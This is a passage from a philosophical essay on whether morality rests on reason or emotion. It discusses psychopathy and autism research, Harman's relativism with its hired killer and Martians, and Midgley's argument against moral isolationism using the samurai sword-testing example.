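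To challenge conceptual rationalism, Nichols asked students about an imaginary psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that the man really does understand that it is wrong. This result only slightly weakens Smith's view, because Smith can agree that the man understands and still hold that the man is irrational not to care, which the students weren't asked about.

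Zarpentine uses psychopaths to challenge a further claim, that the requirements of reason rationalists appeal to exist. If they don't, and conceptual rationalism is true, then nothing is morally required of anyone. Zarpentine suggests that we may need to give up rationalism to save morality.

Nichols bases his case against empirical rationalism on Blair's experiments, which he takes to show that psychopathic offenders judge moral questions abnormally. He concludes that psychopathic people lack an emotional response to suffering, after ruling out deficits in intelligence and perspective-taking. Many of them are as intelligent as other people, and they seem to understand other people's perspectives well enough to deceive them. Autistic children often struggle with perspective-taking, yet Blair found in 1996 that they could distinguish hitting someone from breaking a convention. In Nichols's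 view, most people's moral judgements come from an emotional response to suffering combined with a set of rules against harming others.

The evidence that psychopathic people judge abnormally is weak. Sackris points out that only six psychopathic men in Blair's original experiment failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule as the other men did, and every later attempt to replicate the result has failed. If psychopathic people judge much as others do, there is no abnormality for a missing emotion to explain. If they also feel much less than others, their normal answers suggest that moral judgement does not require the feeling.

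Nichols has another argument that doesn't rely on the six men. A review published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, describes his example of Martians who are as rational as we are but have different emotions. He thinks they would not share our moral norms. He argues that since nothing independent shows our emotions are the right ones, our condemnation of the Martians is justified only relative to creatures with emotions like ours. We can be appalled by them, but we can't say they are making an intellectual mistake.

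Nichols's conclusion is close to Street's, though he argues for it from evidence about human psychology. That evidence may show how human beings normally acquire their norms, but it can't rule out that a Martian without pity would work out by reasoning that it ought not to hurt anyone. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks some real people come close to doing this.

### Kennett's argument from autism

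Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, rejects the common explanation that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers say that autistic people also lack empathy, yet many are conscientious, so a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. Kennett thinks the difference is that autistic people have a "reverence for reason", a phrase she takes from Kant. They want to find out what they ought to do and then do it, and she considers this enough for moral agency.

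Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, once met someone who was sobbing with grief and too upset to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks this shows a concern to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be.

Bollard objects that Kennett treats two deficits, one in reading minds and one in sharing feelings, as a single deficit. Kennett describes empathy as imagining oneself in another's situation and then coming to share the other's feeling, an account similar to Adam Smith's. If people could share a feeling only after successfully imagining the other's situation, a person who was bad at reading minds would also be bad at sharing feelings. But a person can have the first deficit without the second. In one study that Bollard describes,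 parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed responded emotionally just as often. In another study, autistic participants had trouble telling from photographs what people were feeling, but once the researchers told them, their emotional reactions matched everyone else's.

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) directly compared psychopathic tendencies and autism in *Feeling, caring, knowing*. They tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies, 21 with autism, 23 with conduct problems but without marked callousness, and 31 for comparison. To test perspective-taking, they told the boys a story about a boy who hides chocolate from a girl, and asked where the girl thinks it is and where the boy thinks she will look. They also asked the boys how much they would care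 about the feelings of someone they had attacked, and how guilty they would feel if they had made a quiet girl cry.

The autistic boys had difficulty with perspective-taking but reported about as much concern for victims as the comparison boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern and less fear, but their perspective-taking was not significantly worse than normal. The boys who only had conduct problems did not differ from the comparison boys, so bad behaviour alone doesn't explain the lower concern. However, the researchers selected the boys with psychopathic tendencies partly because their teachers rated them as callous. They also measured concern by asking the boys themselves, and a boy who wants to seem tough may give the same answers as one who feels nothing.

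The contrast is imperfect. Maguire, Warman and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, reviewed 36 studies and found that autistic people seem to have somewhat more callous and unemotional traits than the general population. Among the boys Jones and colleagues tested, teachers' ratings of callousness averaged 26.8 for the autistic boys, 20.0 for the comparison boys and 41.7 for the boys with psychopathic tendencies. The teachers may have mistaken awkwardness for coldness. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that misunderstanding is mutual, because non-autistic people often fail to empathise with autistic people, which limits their moral agency towards them.

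If Bollard is right, autistic people still share others' feelings once they know about them, so their conscientiousness doesn't show that anyone could be moral without sharing others' feelings. Kennett needs examples of people who feel nothing when others suffer and avoid hurting them only because they think it wrong. Jones and colleagues mention an earlier study of children with both autism and psychopathic tendencies, who had difficulty with both kinds of empathy. But the researchers had selected autistic children who behaved antisocially, so the study can't show whether a child with both difficulties could be good.

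Sinclair's story is ambiguous too. Bollard suggests that Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when someone cries, or to comfort a person in distress. Only the wish to do what was right would be reverence for reason in Kant's sense.

Bollard doesn't conclude that Hume was right. Kant himself thought people have a duty to cultivate compassion, and told them not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons in order to spare themselves painful feelings. Bollard proposes that affective empathy alerts people to situations in which they have a duty. She says a psychopath who lacks it can't even become aware of the morally relevant facts. That seems too strong, because she also says that psychopaths understand other people's feelings very well. Pete didn't need to share his mother's pain to know about it, since she was visibly suffering and had asked for his help.

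### Whether psychopathic people reason well

Nichols assumed that nothing is wrong with the way psychopathic people reason, but Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reason is impaired. She concludes that rationalists can explain their immorality as well as sentimentalists can.

She relies on experiments on learning and planning, a field in which the psychologist Joseph Newman did much of the work. In some, participants have to learn when to press a button, because a press sometimes wins money and sometimes loses it. Psychopathic offenders learn which presses win money but are worse than other offenders at holding back from those that lose it.

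In 1987 Newman and his colleagues gave prisoners a card game that they could stop whenever they liked. Nine of the first ten cards won, eight of the next ten won, and so on until the last ten all lost. If each card wins or loses one coin, someone who stops after 40 cards is 20 coins ahead, while someone who plays all 100 ends up 10 coins down. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more than the others. When the game made them wait five seconds after each card and showed them a running record of their results, the difference disappeared.

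The prisoners wanted the money, so they failed by their own standards, which makes them irrational even in the thin sense. They seem to concentrate on their goal and miss signs that they should change course. Such a person might overlook the harm he does to others the same way he overlooks his own losses. He would also be bad at applying Kant's test, which requires stepping back from a plan to ask what would happen if everyone acted on it.

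But many people plan badly without being callous. A compulsive gambler may ruin his family and feel terrible about it. If Pete's only problem had been a narrow focus, his mother's request would have redirected his attention, much as the pause redirected the card players'. Maibom's evidence also fits the impulsiveness of psychopaths better than their coldness.

Zavaliy (2012) argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoralists irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. The distinction between thin and thick rationality helps explain why. In the thin sense, being irrational means pursuing your own ends badly, so the charge is false of amoralists who pursue theirs well. The thick sense also counts ignoring moral reasons as irrational. A rationalist can't use the charge in this sense as evidence that morality comes from reason, because it already assumes that ignoring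 moral reasons is irrational.

Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists would do better to accept that the defect is emotional and say that emotions help people respond to reasons. This reply makes the evidence from psychopathy much less decisive. Someone may stay in a kitchen full of gas because he can't smell it, but the gas would be dangerous even if nobody could. Similarly, a missing emotion could explain why Pete ignored his mother whether emotions create moral reasons or only help us notice them. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence.

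### Judging that an act is wrong without caring

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If Pete knew that he ought to help but felt no inclination to, he is a counterexample. Despite the similar name, this view is distinct from Williams's view about internal reasons. It concerns judgements, and a person can judge that he ought to do something when he has no reason to. Its opponents, the externalists, think that motivation comes from a separate desire, which some people may lack.

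Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. An externalist can explain this by saying that she wants to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about their friends and honesty, and he calls a basic desire to do whatever is right a fetish. But Kennett admires this same desire in Sinclair, and it hardly seems like a fetish in someone trying to work out how to help a sobbing stranger.

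Many internalists deny that psychopaths make real moral judgements. Sackris quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who says that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't", and Victor Kumar, who credits them only with "proto moral judgments". On this view, a psychopath who calls an act wrong is only reporting what other people think, as an atheist might when calling it sinful. That may well be true of some prisoners. But internalists need evidence besides psychopaths' lack of motivation, because otherwise no counterexample could count against their view. Psychopaths' apparent failure to distinguish moral from conventional rules seemed to provide such evidence, but psychopathic offenders turned out to draw the distinction.

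The philosopher Adina Roskies also challenged this reply, using a different group of patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, had been damaged in adulthood. They still gave normal answers to moral questions but showed little of the usual bodily response to emotional pictures, and often behaved badly. Since they had learned moral words before the injury, it is hard to say that they never understood them. Kennett and Cordelia Fine answered that the patients were mostly judging imaginary cases, so their answers don't show that any of them ever thought "I ought to do this now" without feeling any motivation to do it.

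Smith's version of internalism has another defence, because it says only that a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it or else is practically irrational. To use Maibom's findings in that defence, Smith would have to show that the impairment stops the moral judgement from motivating, and a tendency to play too many cards doesn't show that.

Internalists can also say that psychopaths have some moral motivation, though too little to affect what they do. Bollard quotes one who was asked whether he felt bad when he had to hurt someone. He said "Yeah, sometimes", and compared it with squashing a bug. Internalism requires only a faint reluctance, and nobody has shown that any psychopath lacks it.

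The same psychopaths can't support both Nichols's case against empirical rationalism and the case against internalism. Nichols's case requires that they judge morally badly because they lack feeling, while the case against internalism requires that they judge well but don't care.

### Morality without empathy

Prinz is a sentimentalist, but he doesn't think morality rests on empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2011), he argues that people don't need empathy to make moral judgements, to learn them or to act on them. Someone can condemn tax evasion without having a victim in mind to empathise with. Children can learn that stealing is wrong from their parents' anger and disappointment. In Prinz's view, moral judgements express emotions such as anger, guilt and disgust, which also motivate people more strongly than empathy does.

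Studies of psychopathy can't easily settle whether he or Blair is right. Clinicians describe psychopathic people as having shallow emotions in general, so a psychopathic person who lacked empathy might also lack guilt. Even if that person's moral judgements were abnormal, we couldn't tell which missing emotion was responsible.

In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom uses "empathy" to mean feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everybody else in the dark. One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson about a girl called Sheri Summers, who has a fatal illness and is waiting for treatment to ease her pain. Participants could move her ahead of other children on the waiting list, some of whom needed the treatment more. Batson asked some participants to imagine her feelings and others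 to stay objective. Most of the first group moved her up, while most of the second did not.

Hume and Adam Smith knew that sympathy favours people close to us. Hume's remedy was to take a general point of view, and Smith's was to imagine an impartial spectator. Bloom's evidence likewise shows that empathy needs correcting, but empathy may still be necessary. Bloom makes a better point when he distinguishes caring about someone from sharing her feelings. Pete might have felt his mother's pain and escaped it by leaving the house. To go to the shops, he had to want *her* to feel better. A calm nurse wants that for her patients without sharing their suffering. If Bloom is right, tests of shared feeling can miss what matters most about Pete.

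### No separate moral faculty

Both sides have mostly assumed that a person's moral judgement can be impaired without affecting the rest of his mind. Sackris doubts this because he thinks it would require a part of the brain, or a set of emotions, devoted to moral judgement. He finds no good evidence of either.

He illustrates this general capacity with the American psychologist Joshua Greene's comparison of the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick intuitions, many of them emotional, and the manual mode is slower, general-purpose reasoning. People use both for all sorts of decisions.

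Sackris applies the same argument to emotion. If feelings guide choices in general, a person with weak feelings should have trouble choosing food and clothes too. He cites a patient who lay alert but silent after a severe brain injury. When she recovered, she said she'd had nothing to say because nothing had mattered to her. Psychopathic people, by contrast, are often impulsive and promiscuous, which is hard to explain if they have little feeling of any kind.

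This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that psychopathic people hardly feel anything. It is less effective against Blair, who claimed only that they respond weakly to other people's distress and found that they respond normally to threats. The argument also assumes that only damage to a special moral faculty could affect moral judgement alone. But a colour-blind man misjudges tomatoes even though there is no special faculty for judging them, and on Blair's theory psychopathic people likewise lack something that moral judgement depends on. Sackris's stronger point is that nobody has reliably found the impairment that such theories are meant to explain.

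### Different values, an impairment, or neither

Some philosophers would treat psychopathy as a different set of values. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026) argues in *Introduction to the emotional grammar of psychopaths* that psychopaths live by an "alternative normative order" and are not failed versions of everyone else. On this account, they understand other minds well but lack ordinary sympathy, which lets them act strategically and pretend to be moral.

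But a person can act strategically without having norms of his own. It is also unclear whether psychopathic people would keep their values if they reasoned better and knew more. The card players fell short of their own aims and did better once they had to pause. The sex offender who didn't find fear unpleasant didn't understand what his victims went through.

Whether psychopaths count as impaired depends partly on which abilities an agent needs. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* distinguishes philosophers who think a general ability to reason about what to do is enough for moral responsibility from those who also require an ability to grasp and respond to moral reasons. The second ability is hard to define. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, criticises an argument that psychopaths' emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons and so not criminally responsible.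 He finds "insensitive to reasons" ambiguous. A man might be insensitive to his victim's pain because he doesn't notice it, because he notices it and sees no reason to stop, or because, like most ordinary wrongdoers, he sees a reason and ignores it.

Courts have faced this question. At the murderer Brian Dugan's death-penalty hearing in 2009, Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who studies psychopathy, testified for the defence that emotion may not inform a psychopath's choices as it does other people's. Sackris thinks such evidence is too uncertain to affect a sentence. He is probably right that a diagnosis alone shouldn't affect it, because a diagnosis doesn't establish that a particular man couldn't recognise a reason or act on it.

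People with psychopathy vary too much to be classed together as rational agents with radically different values or as agents with one known impairment. The checklist groups men who can't stick to a plan with men who plan patiently and don't care whom they hurt. A man of the second kind who reasoned well and knew exactly what his victims felt could be a rational agent with different values. Even he would probably want money, comfort and admiration, as his victims do, and differ from them mainly in how little he cared about hurting them to get these things.

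## A hired killer and an invader from space who have no reason to listen

A hired killer may love his relatives, keep his word to his employers and plan his work carefully, and still see nothing wrong with shooting a stranger. Gilbert Harman used such a man as an example in a 1975 paper defending moral relativism, later published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). The man works contentedly for Murder, Incorporated, and his job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. He learned as a child to honour members of the "family" and despise everybody else. Telling him that he ought not to kill Ortcutt would only amuse him. We could give him a reason to stop by warning him that the police might catch him, but not by appealing to Ortcutt's life.

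Harman also imagines intelligent beings from space landing on Earth with no concern for human life or happiness. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We would call them terrible enemies and try to drive them off or destroy them. Similarly, we can call the hired killer a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman considers it a "misuse of language" to say that the killer ought not to kill Ortcutt.

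Harman also uses a real example, Hitler. He finds it too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, and says we would rather call him evil. This might be only because "ought not" is too mild for such a crime. Harman tries to rule out that explanation by describing Stalin as an admirer might see him. This Stalin foresees that his policy will kill millions and dreads it, but goes ahead in anguish because he believes the alternative is worse. Saying that he ought not to have done it sounds less odd. Harman concludes that it sounds odd to say this of Hitler because Hitler was beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to.

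The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a conscience, because Stalin, as his admirer sees him, also has a much better motive than Hitler. That makes his conduct seem less evil, which may be why "ought not" sounds less feeble in his case.

### What "ought" implies

Harman calls statements such as "He ought not to have done that" and "It was wrong of him to do that" inner judgements. Neither "He is evil" nor "What he did was wrong" is an inner judgement. Harman accepts that what Hitler did was wrong, but finds it odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to do it. He also allows other uses of "ought". Detectives waiting at the bank can say that the killer ought to arrive soon, meaning that they expect him, or that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be the sensible way to carry out his plan. Anyone can say that there ought not to be hired killers, meaning that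 it is terrible that they exist.

His argument about the killer goes roughly as follows:

1. A speaker who says that someone morally ought not to do something implies that he has a reason not to do it, and that she and her listeners endorse this reason.
2. A person's reasons come from his own goals, desires and intentions, which may include an intention to keep an agreement with other people.
3. The killer has no goal or desire that gives him such a reason to spare Ortcutt, and he has accepted no agreement that protects outsiders.
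4. He therefore has no such reason.
5. So anyone who says that he morally ought not to kill Ortcutt implies something false.

The premise about where reasons come from is a version of Williams's view that all reasons are internal. Harman doesn't defend it in this paper, and says he will assume that Kant was wrong to think reason could motivate people by itself. A Kantian or a normative realist can therefore accept the rest of the argument and reject its conclusion.

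Harman's own account of practical reasoning casts doubt on the premise that the killer has no reason to spare Ortcutt. He thinks that people deciding what to do try to make their attitudes coherent, partly by getting rid of arbitrary distinctions, and he uses this to explain why we object to cruelty to animals, with whom we have no agreement. The killer already values some people's lives, and it seems arbitrary to care about a colleague's life and not a bank manager's, so he may have some reason to spare Ortcutt. But Harman says that habit and desire can outweigh coherence, and on his account a weak reason isn't enough to show that the killer ought to spare him. Harman analyses "ought" as a relation between an agent, an action, certain considerations and certain motivating attitudes, which holds roughly when, given those attitudes and considerations, the best reasons support the agent's doing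 the action. The invaders are a safer example for Harman, because he can stipulate that they care about no human being.

### Whether it is false or merely useless to tell him

Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it is odd to tell the killer that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but thinks this is because it will do no good. He contrasts the killer with a car, which can't understand or act on any reason. It therefore makes no sense to tell a car that it ought not to have run over a pedestrian. But if we told the killer that everybody has a job to do and that he ought to go and kill Ortcutt, he would understand and probably agree. Lomasky infers that if "You ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, its denial must make sense too.

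But the denial of "You ought to kill Ortcutt" is "It is not the case that you ought to kill Ortcutt", which Harman can accept. "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" is a stronger claim. Harman can also agree that the killer fully understands this claim and still hold that it implies something false.

Lomasky has a better example, in which we talk about the killer to somebody else. Suppose an earnest Kantian is distressed by the thought of murder, but knows the killer has promised to carry it out and believes that people should keep their promises. She asks for advice. We could quite naturally tell her that the killer ought not to kill Ortcutt. Nothing about the killer has changed, so if the remark no longer sounds odd, his lack of a motive can't be what made it odd before. Harman could insist that we and the Kantian are both mistaken about the killer's reasons. He would then have to rely on his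 theory of reasons, because our sense of what sounds odd would no longer support him.

It sounds odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination, and Lomasky attributes this to the enormity of the crime. Similarly, if a friend ran over a pedestrian and we calmly observed that it is wrong to run people over, the remark would be ludicrous, though true. Futility doesn't explain the oddness in Hitler's case, since nobody who says this today is trying to change his mind.

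### Bargains and rights

Harman also has an argument that doesn't depend on what sounds odd. He hypothesizes that morality consists of an implicit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others do too. He uses this to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, we think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others who will die without his organs. According to Harman, rich and poor both gain from an agreement not to harm one another. But a strong principle of mutual aid would require the rich and strong to do most of the helping and get little in return, so they accept only a weak one.

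Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, doubts that the bargaining would end this way. If the rich care only about their own interests, it is unclear why they would accept any duty of charity. He also cites Christopher New's objection that a poor but strong man has little reason to promise not to harm a rich but weak neighbour. Lomasky adds that babies cannot bargain, yet we think it very wrong to kill them. Since rich and poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, they might well agree to let the doctor cut up the healthy patient.

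Lomasky prefers an explanation based on natural rights, in the tradition of John Locke. Each person has his own life to lead, and anyone who harms him interferes with it. A strong duty to help would also interfere, because everyone would always have to be available for other people's projects. Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, replied that the two views are compatible and that only relativism gives natural rights a plausible foundation. Lomasky answered that people have natural rights simply because they are people, whereas an agreement binds only those who have made it. He seems right, because if Ortcutt's right to life depended on the killer's agreement, it would not protect him from a killer who had not agreed.

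Natural rights would explain why killing Ortcutt is wrong, but Harman could still ask what reason the killer has to respect those rights. Lomasky aimed his theory of rights at the argument about harming and helping, and admits he hasn't shown the theory to be true.

### Reasons the killer doesn't recognise

The American philosopher William Frankena replied more directly to the premise about reasons. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, reports that Frankena distinguished motivating reasons from justifying reasons, and explained a justifying reason as a reason to think that one ought to do something. The killer could then have a justifying reason to spare Ortcutt without having any motive to do so. Harman objects that Frankena gives no evidence that the word "reason" is ambiguous. He also thinks the explanation is circular, because to think that one ought to do something is to think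 that one has reasons to do it. If these are only reasons to think that one ought to do it, the explanation again depends on the thought that one ought to do it.

Defenders of external reasons can avoid the circle by refusing, as Parfit did, to define reasons in other terms. They can say that Ortcutt's death counts against shooting him whether or not the killer cares. On that view, people can make all four kinds of judgement about the killer: that the murder is bad, that he has reason not to commit it, that he is to blame, and that someone should stop him. Harman's cases don't show that this view is wrong, and he would need an argument like Williams's to do so.

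One could also reply that a person can be morally required to do something he has no reason to do. Foot, who allowed that a villain need not be irrational, could condemn the killer without claiming that he has a reason to stop. Harman resists this by distinguishing moral demands from legal ones. The law can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it, but Harman would then say that the person has a legal obligation, not that he "ought" to obey. Even if Harman is right about "ought", critics could say that the killer has a moral obligation to spare Ortcutt, and leave open whether he has any reason to fulfil it.

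### Three kinds of relativism

Harman's 1978 paper distinguishes three views that people call moral relativism. According to normative moral relativism, two people can be subject to different moral demands without sharing a more basic moral demand that explains the difference. If Jack has borrowed ten dollars from George and Mary hasn't, only Jack has to pay George. This isn't relativism, because Jack and Mary are both subject to the demand to pay their debts.

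Harman argues for this view from the assumption that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. He believes that some professional criminals reject the demand not to kill without any such failing. If he is right, the demand applies to most people but not to these criminals. Critics may say that some general principle must explain why it applies to some people and not others, and that this principle would be a moral demand on everyone. Harman answers that the principle is only the demand to be rational, which isn't a moral demand.

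Moral judgement relativism holds that the meaning of a moral judgement includes an implicit reference to a person, a group or a set of standards, much as someone who calls George tall must mean tall for a man or for a basketball player. *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism* (1984) objects that Harman never explains what he means by "implicit reference". The view also seems to turn real disagreements into misunderstandings. If one person means that abortion is wrong by her standards and another means that it isn't wrong by his, they don't contradict each other. Harman replies that people who argue normally presuppose that they share the relevant standards. If they discover that they don't, he thinks they should say which standards they mean when they make such judgements.

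Meta-ethical relativism holds that two judgements about the same case can really conflict and both be right. Harman accepts this only for judgements made by people who aren't relativists. A modern physicist can count a Newtonian's statement about an object's mass as right relative to the Newtonian's own frame of reference. Harman would treat an absolutist's moral judgement similarly.

If Harman's argument about the killer works, it supports only normative moral relativism. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* explains why by distinguishing relativism about agents from relativism about the people who judge them. Suppose that Stalin could feel remorse for his killings and Hitler could not, and that this affects whether each man acted wrongly. It would have the same effect no matter who was judging them. So someone can agree that the killer has no reason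 to spare Ortcutt without concluding that her horror at the murder is merely one of many equally correct opinions.

### The Martian test

In a later note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman proposes a test for whether someone is intuitively a relativist. He asks a student to suppose that invulnerable Martians have landed on Earth, that they don't care about human beings, and that they have no reason at all not to harm us. He then asks whether it would be wrong of them to harm us. If the student says no, Harman takes this as strong evidence that she is a relativist. Some students say yes and add that the Martians have a moral reason not to harm us, but take both answers back when Harman reminds them of the supposition. He is inclined to count them as relativists too. Others reply that they thought he meant reasons of self-interest, and that the Martians couldn't lack a moral reason.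 Harman concludes that these students are not relativists.

The philosopher Stephen Stich had already wondered how anyone could test for relativism of Harman's kind. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, he objects to Harman's claim that no moral framework is true. On some theories, calling a statement true is the same as asserting it, so anyone who believes it is wrong to kill animals for food must also believe that this is true, and can't be a relativist. Harman replied that this equivalence doesn't hold for relative statements. If Jack says "I am sick", whether his remark is true doesn't depend on whether Harman is sick.

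Students taking the Martian test don't have to answer questions about truth, but the test has other problems. A student who thinks of the Martians as something like sharks might say they do nothing wrong, and still believe that a single morality binds everyone who can understand it. Students who change their answers may only be working out what follows from their teacher's supposition. A Kantian who considered that supposition impossible would reach the same conclusion if she went along with it. Harman also doesn't mention an answer Foot might have given, that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us even though they have no reason not to. His test seems to measure whether students think an act can be wrong only if the agent has a reason not to do it, which people can believe without being relativists.

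### Blaming someone who can't see the reason

On Harman's view, we can call the killing terrible and try to prevent it, but we can't say that the killer has a moral reason to stop. It is less clear whether we can blame him. We can't if blaming someone includes saying that he ought to have acted otherwise. But Harman does let us call the killer evil, which sounds a lot like blaming him.

Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly when writing about psychopathy. They usually have in mind someone who plans and chooses but can't grasp moral reasons, though that description may fit few people with the diagnosis. Ramplin and Ayob note that philosophers often argue that such a person isn't morally responsible for what he does by comparing him to someone who is colour-blind. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy argues that such a person deserves much less blame than other offenders, even if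 he has learned which acts people call wrong.

Levy thinks blame should depend partly on what a person intends and on which facts he treats as relevant. An ordinary mugger knows that his victim's distress is a moral reason to stop, but gives it too little weight. The psychopath may also know that his victim is distressed and ignore it, but he doesn't see the distress as a moral reason, so he can't ignore it as one. So on Levy's view, he doesn't show the kind of ill will that would justify full blame.

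Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by failing to help hunt down a runaway. We wouldn't condemn him for that. But Levy says that to the psychopath, breaking a rule against assault is no different, since he sees no reason to obey either rule, and that his ignorance therefore seems to excuse him. However, even the psychopath can notice a difference between the two acts, because when he beats somebody up, he can see that he is hurting him.

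Levy also argues that some psychopaths don't fully understand what it is to be a person. Killing a person cuts short the plans he has made for his life, and a man who hardly plans his own future may not appreciate this. One prisoner said he was going to work as an architect, a pilot, a surgeon and a chef, although he wasn't qualified for any of them. Levy acknowledges the argument doesn't cover psychopaths who plan well. He thinks his arguments reduce the blame many psychopaths deserve, and perhaps remove it entirely for some.

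Other philosophers think indifference is enough for blame. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, explains that on some theories people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen, and on others for whatever is properly attributable to them. A psychopath chooses to hurt people, so the dispute is mostly about what we can attribute to him. Dana Nelkin holds that we can't attribute vices such as cruelty to someone who can't respond to moral considerations. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, replies that the psychopath still makes judgements about reasons. If he sees that an act will hurt someone and does it anyway, he implicitly judges that the other person's pain is no reason to refrain. Talbert thinks such a judgement can express a kind of disrespect that justifies blame.

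Nelkin objects that a lack of respect isn't the same as disrespect. A sleeping man shows his neighbours no respect, but he doesn't insult them. But the psychopath, unlike the sleeper, knows that his neighbour will be in pain and decides that it doesn't matter. That seems enough for some blame, provided he understands what the pain is like for his neighbour. The sex offender who didn't find fear unpleasant may not have understood what he was doing to his victims.

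Levy's arguments give us little reason to excuse the hired killer. The killer knows what it would mean to lose a member of his own "family", so he can understand what Ortcutt's relatives will lose. On Talbert's view, we can blame him for deciding that their loss doesn't matter, even if Harman is right that he has no reason to care about it. The invaders might be harder to blame. If they had never felt pain or made plans, they might understand what they were doing to us no better than a shark would.

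All of these philosophers can accept that we may defend ourselves. Harman adds that a moral agreement can limit how its members treat outlaws and enemies. But whether the killer is to blame affects what we may do to him. A judge who thought him blameless could lock him up to protect other bank managers, but she couldn't give him a longer sentence on the grounds that he deserved it.

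## A samurai who tests his sword on a passer-by

Harman's hired killer lives among people who mostly condemn murder. A warrior whose whole society approved of his killings would be harder for an outsider to judge. The standard example comes from *Trying Out One's New Sword* (1981), by the British philosopher Mary Midgley. She had heard that classical Japanese has a word, *tsujigiri*, for trying out a new sword on a chance traveller. A samurai's sword had to slice through a body from the shoulder to the opposite side in one blow. If he bungled the stroke, he might lose his honour, offend his ancestors and even let down his emperor. So he tested the sword on any passer-by who wasn't another samurai.

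Midgley argues against what she calls moral isolationism, the view that the world consists of separate societies, each with its own system of thought, and that outsiders can never understand one well enough to judge it. People usually adopt this view out of respect for other cultures. Midgley answers that we can't respect what we find entirely unintelligible, because to respect someone we have to know enough about him to form a favourable opinion.

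Isolationism differs from moral relativism. Relativists can understand the samurai and still condemn him by their own standards. An argument could therefore refute isolationism without refuting relativism.

### Praise, self-criticism and mixed cultures

Midgley asks whether, if we can't judge other cultures, people in those cultures are equally unable to judge ours. She describes a South American Indian who spent about two weeks in a Brazilian town for an operation that saved his life. Back in his village he criticised the white Brazilians' way of life, and an anthropologist called his remarks "a damning indictment of Western civilization". Midgley wonders whether two weeks in old Japan would entitle us to indict the samurai. She thinks outsiders can criticise a society fairly, though they usually need longer than that. Isolationists contradict themselves if they welcome outsiders' criticism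 of the West, but they could consistently dismiss the Indian's remarks too.

Midgley's argument about praise is harder to answer. If we can't understand the samurai well enough to criticise them, we can't understand them well enough to admire their discipline either. This is a serious problem for isolationists, most of whom do want to admire other cultures. Relativists avoid it because they can praise and blame as long as they admit whose standards they are using. They can also judge in Midgley's sense, which is to form an opinion and express it when called for.

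She also argues that we need other societies to judge our own. The French essayist Montaigne used one this way in *Of Cannibals*, which Fricker discusses in *Styles of Moral Relativism*. He agreed that it was savage of people in the New World to eat the dead, but he thought it worse to torture a living man, as his countrymen had done to their neighbours in France's religious wars. He couldn't have made that comparison without judging both practices.

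Midgley then goes too far in claiming that without such comparisons we could not judge our own actions, so that isolationism amounts to a ban on moral reasoning. A Frenchman who had never heard of cannibals could still condemn torture by thinking about the man on the rack, though isolationism would make his thinking narrower.

Finally, Midgley points out that cultures have always been mixtures. British culture grew out of influences including Greek, Jewish, Roman, Norse and Celtic ones, and it could not have absorbed any of them if outsiders could never understand a foreign way of life. This refutes the view that societies are sealed off from one another. It also raises a problem for relativists who say that an act is right if the agent's culture approves of it, because a woman with one grandmother from Jamaica and another from Scotland may belong to several cultures that disagree. Relativists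 like Harman can avoid this problem because they hold that a moral demand applies to the people who accept it, whatever their culture.

Midgley describes what happens when somebody calls the samurai brutal. An objector protests that we have no right to criticise another culture, but he usually goes on to explain the ideals of discipline and devotion behind the custom, and may add that the travellers accepted the arrangement. To replace an unfavourable judgement with a favourable one in this way, he has to appeal to standards that his listeners share. The idea that consent makes such a killing respectable is modern and Western, Midgley notes, and would have greatly surprised a samurai.

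She concludes that if we accept a serious moral truth about one culture, we must apply it to others wherever circumstances allow. Relativists would reject this because they deny that what is true relative to one framework must be true relative to another. Like Davidson's interpreter, the listener needs some common ground with the samurai to understand him, but finding it doesn't show that any standard is correct for everyone.

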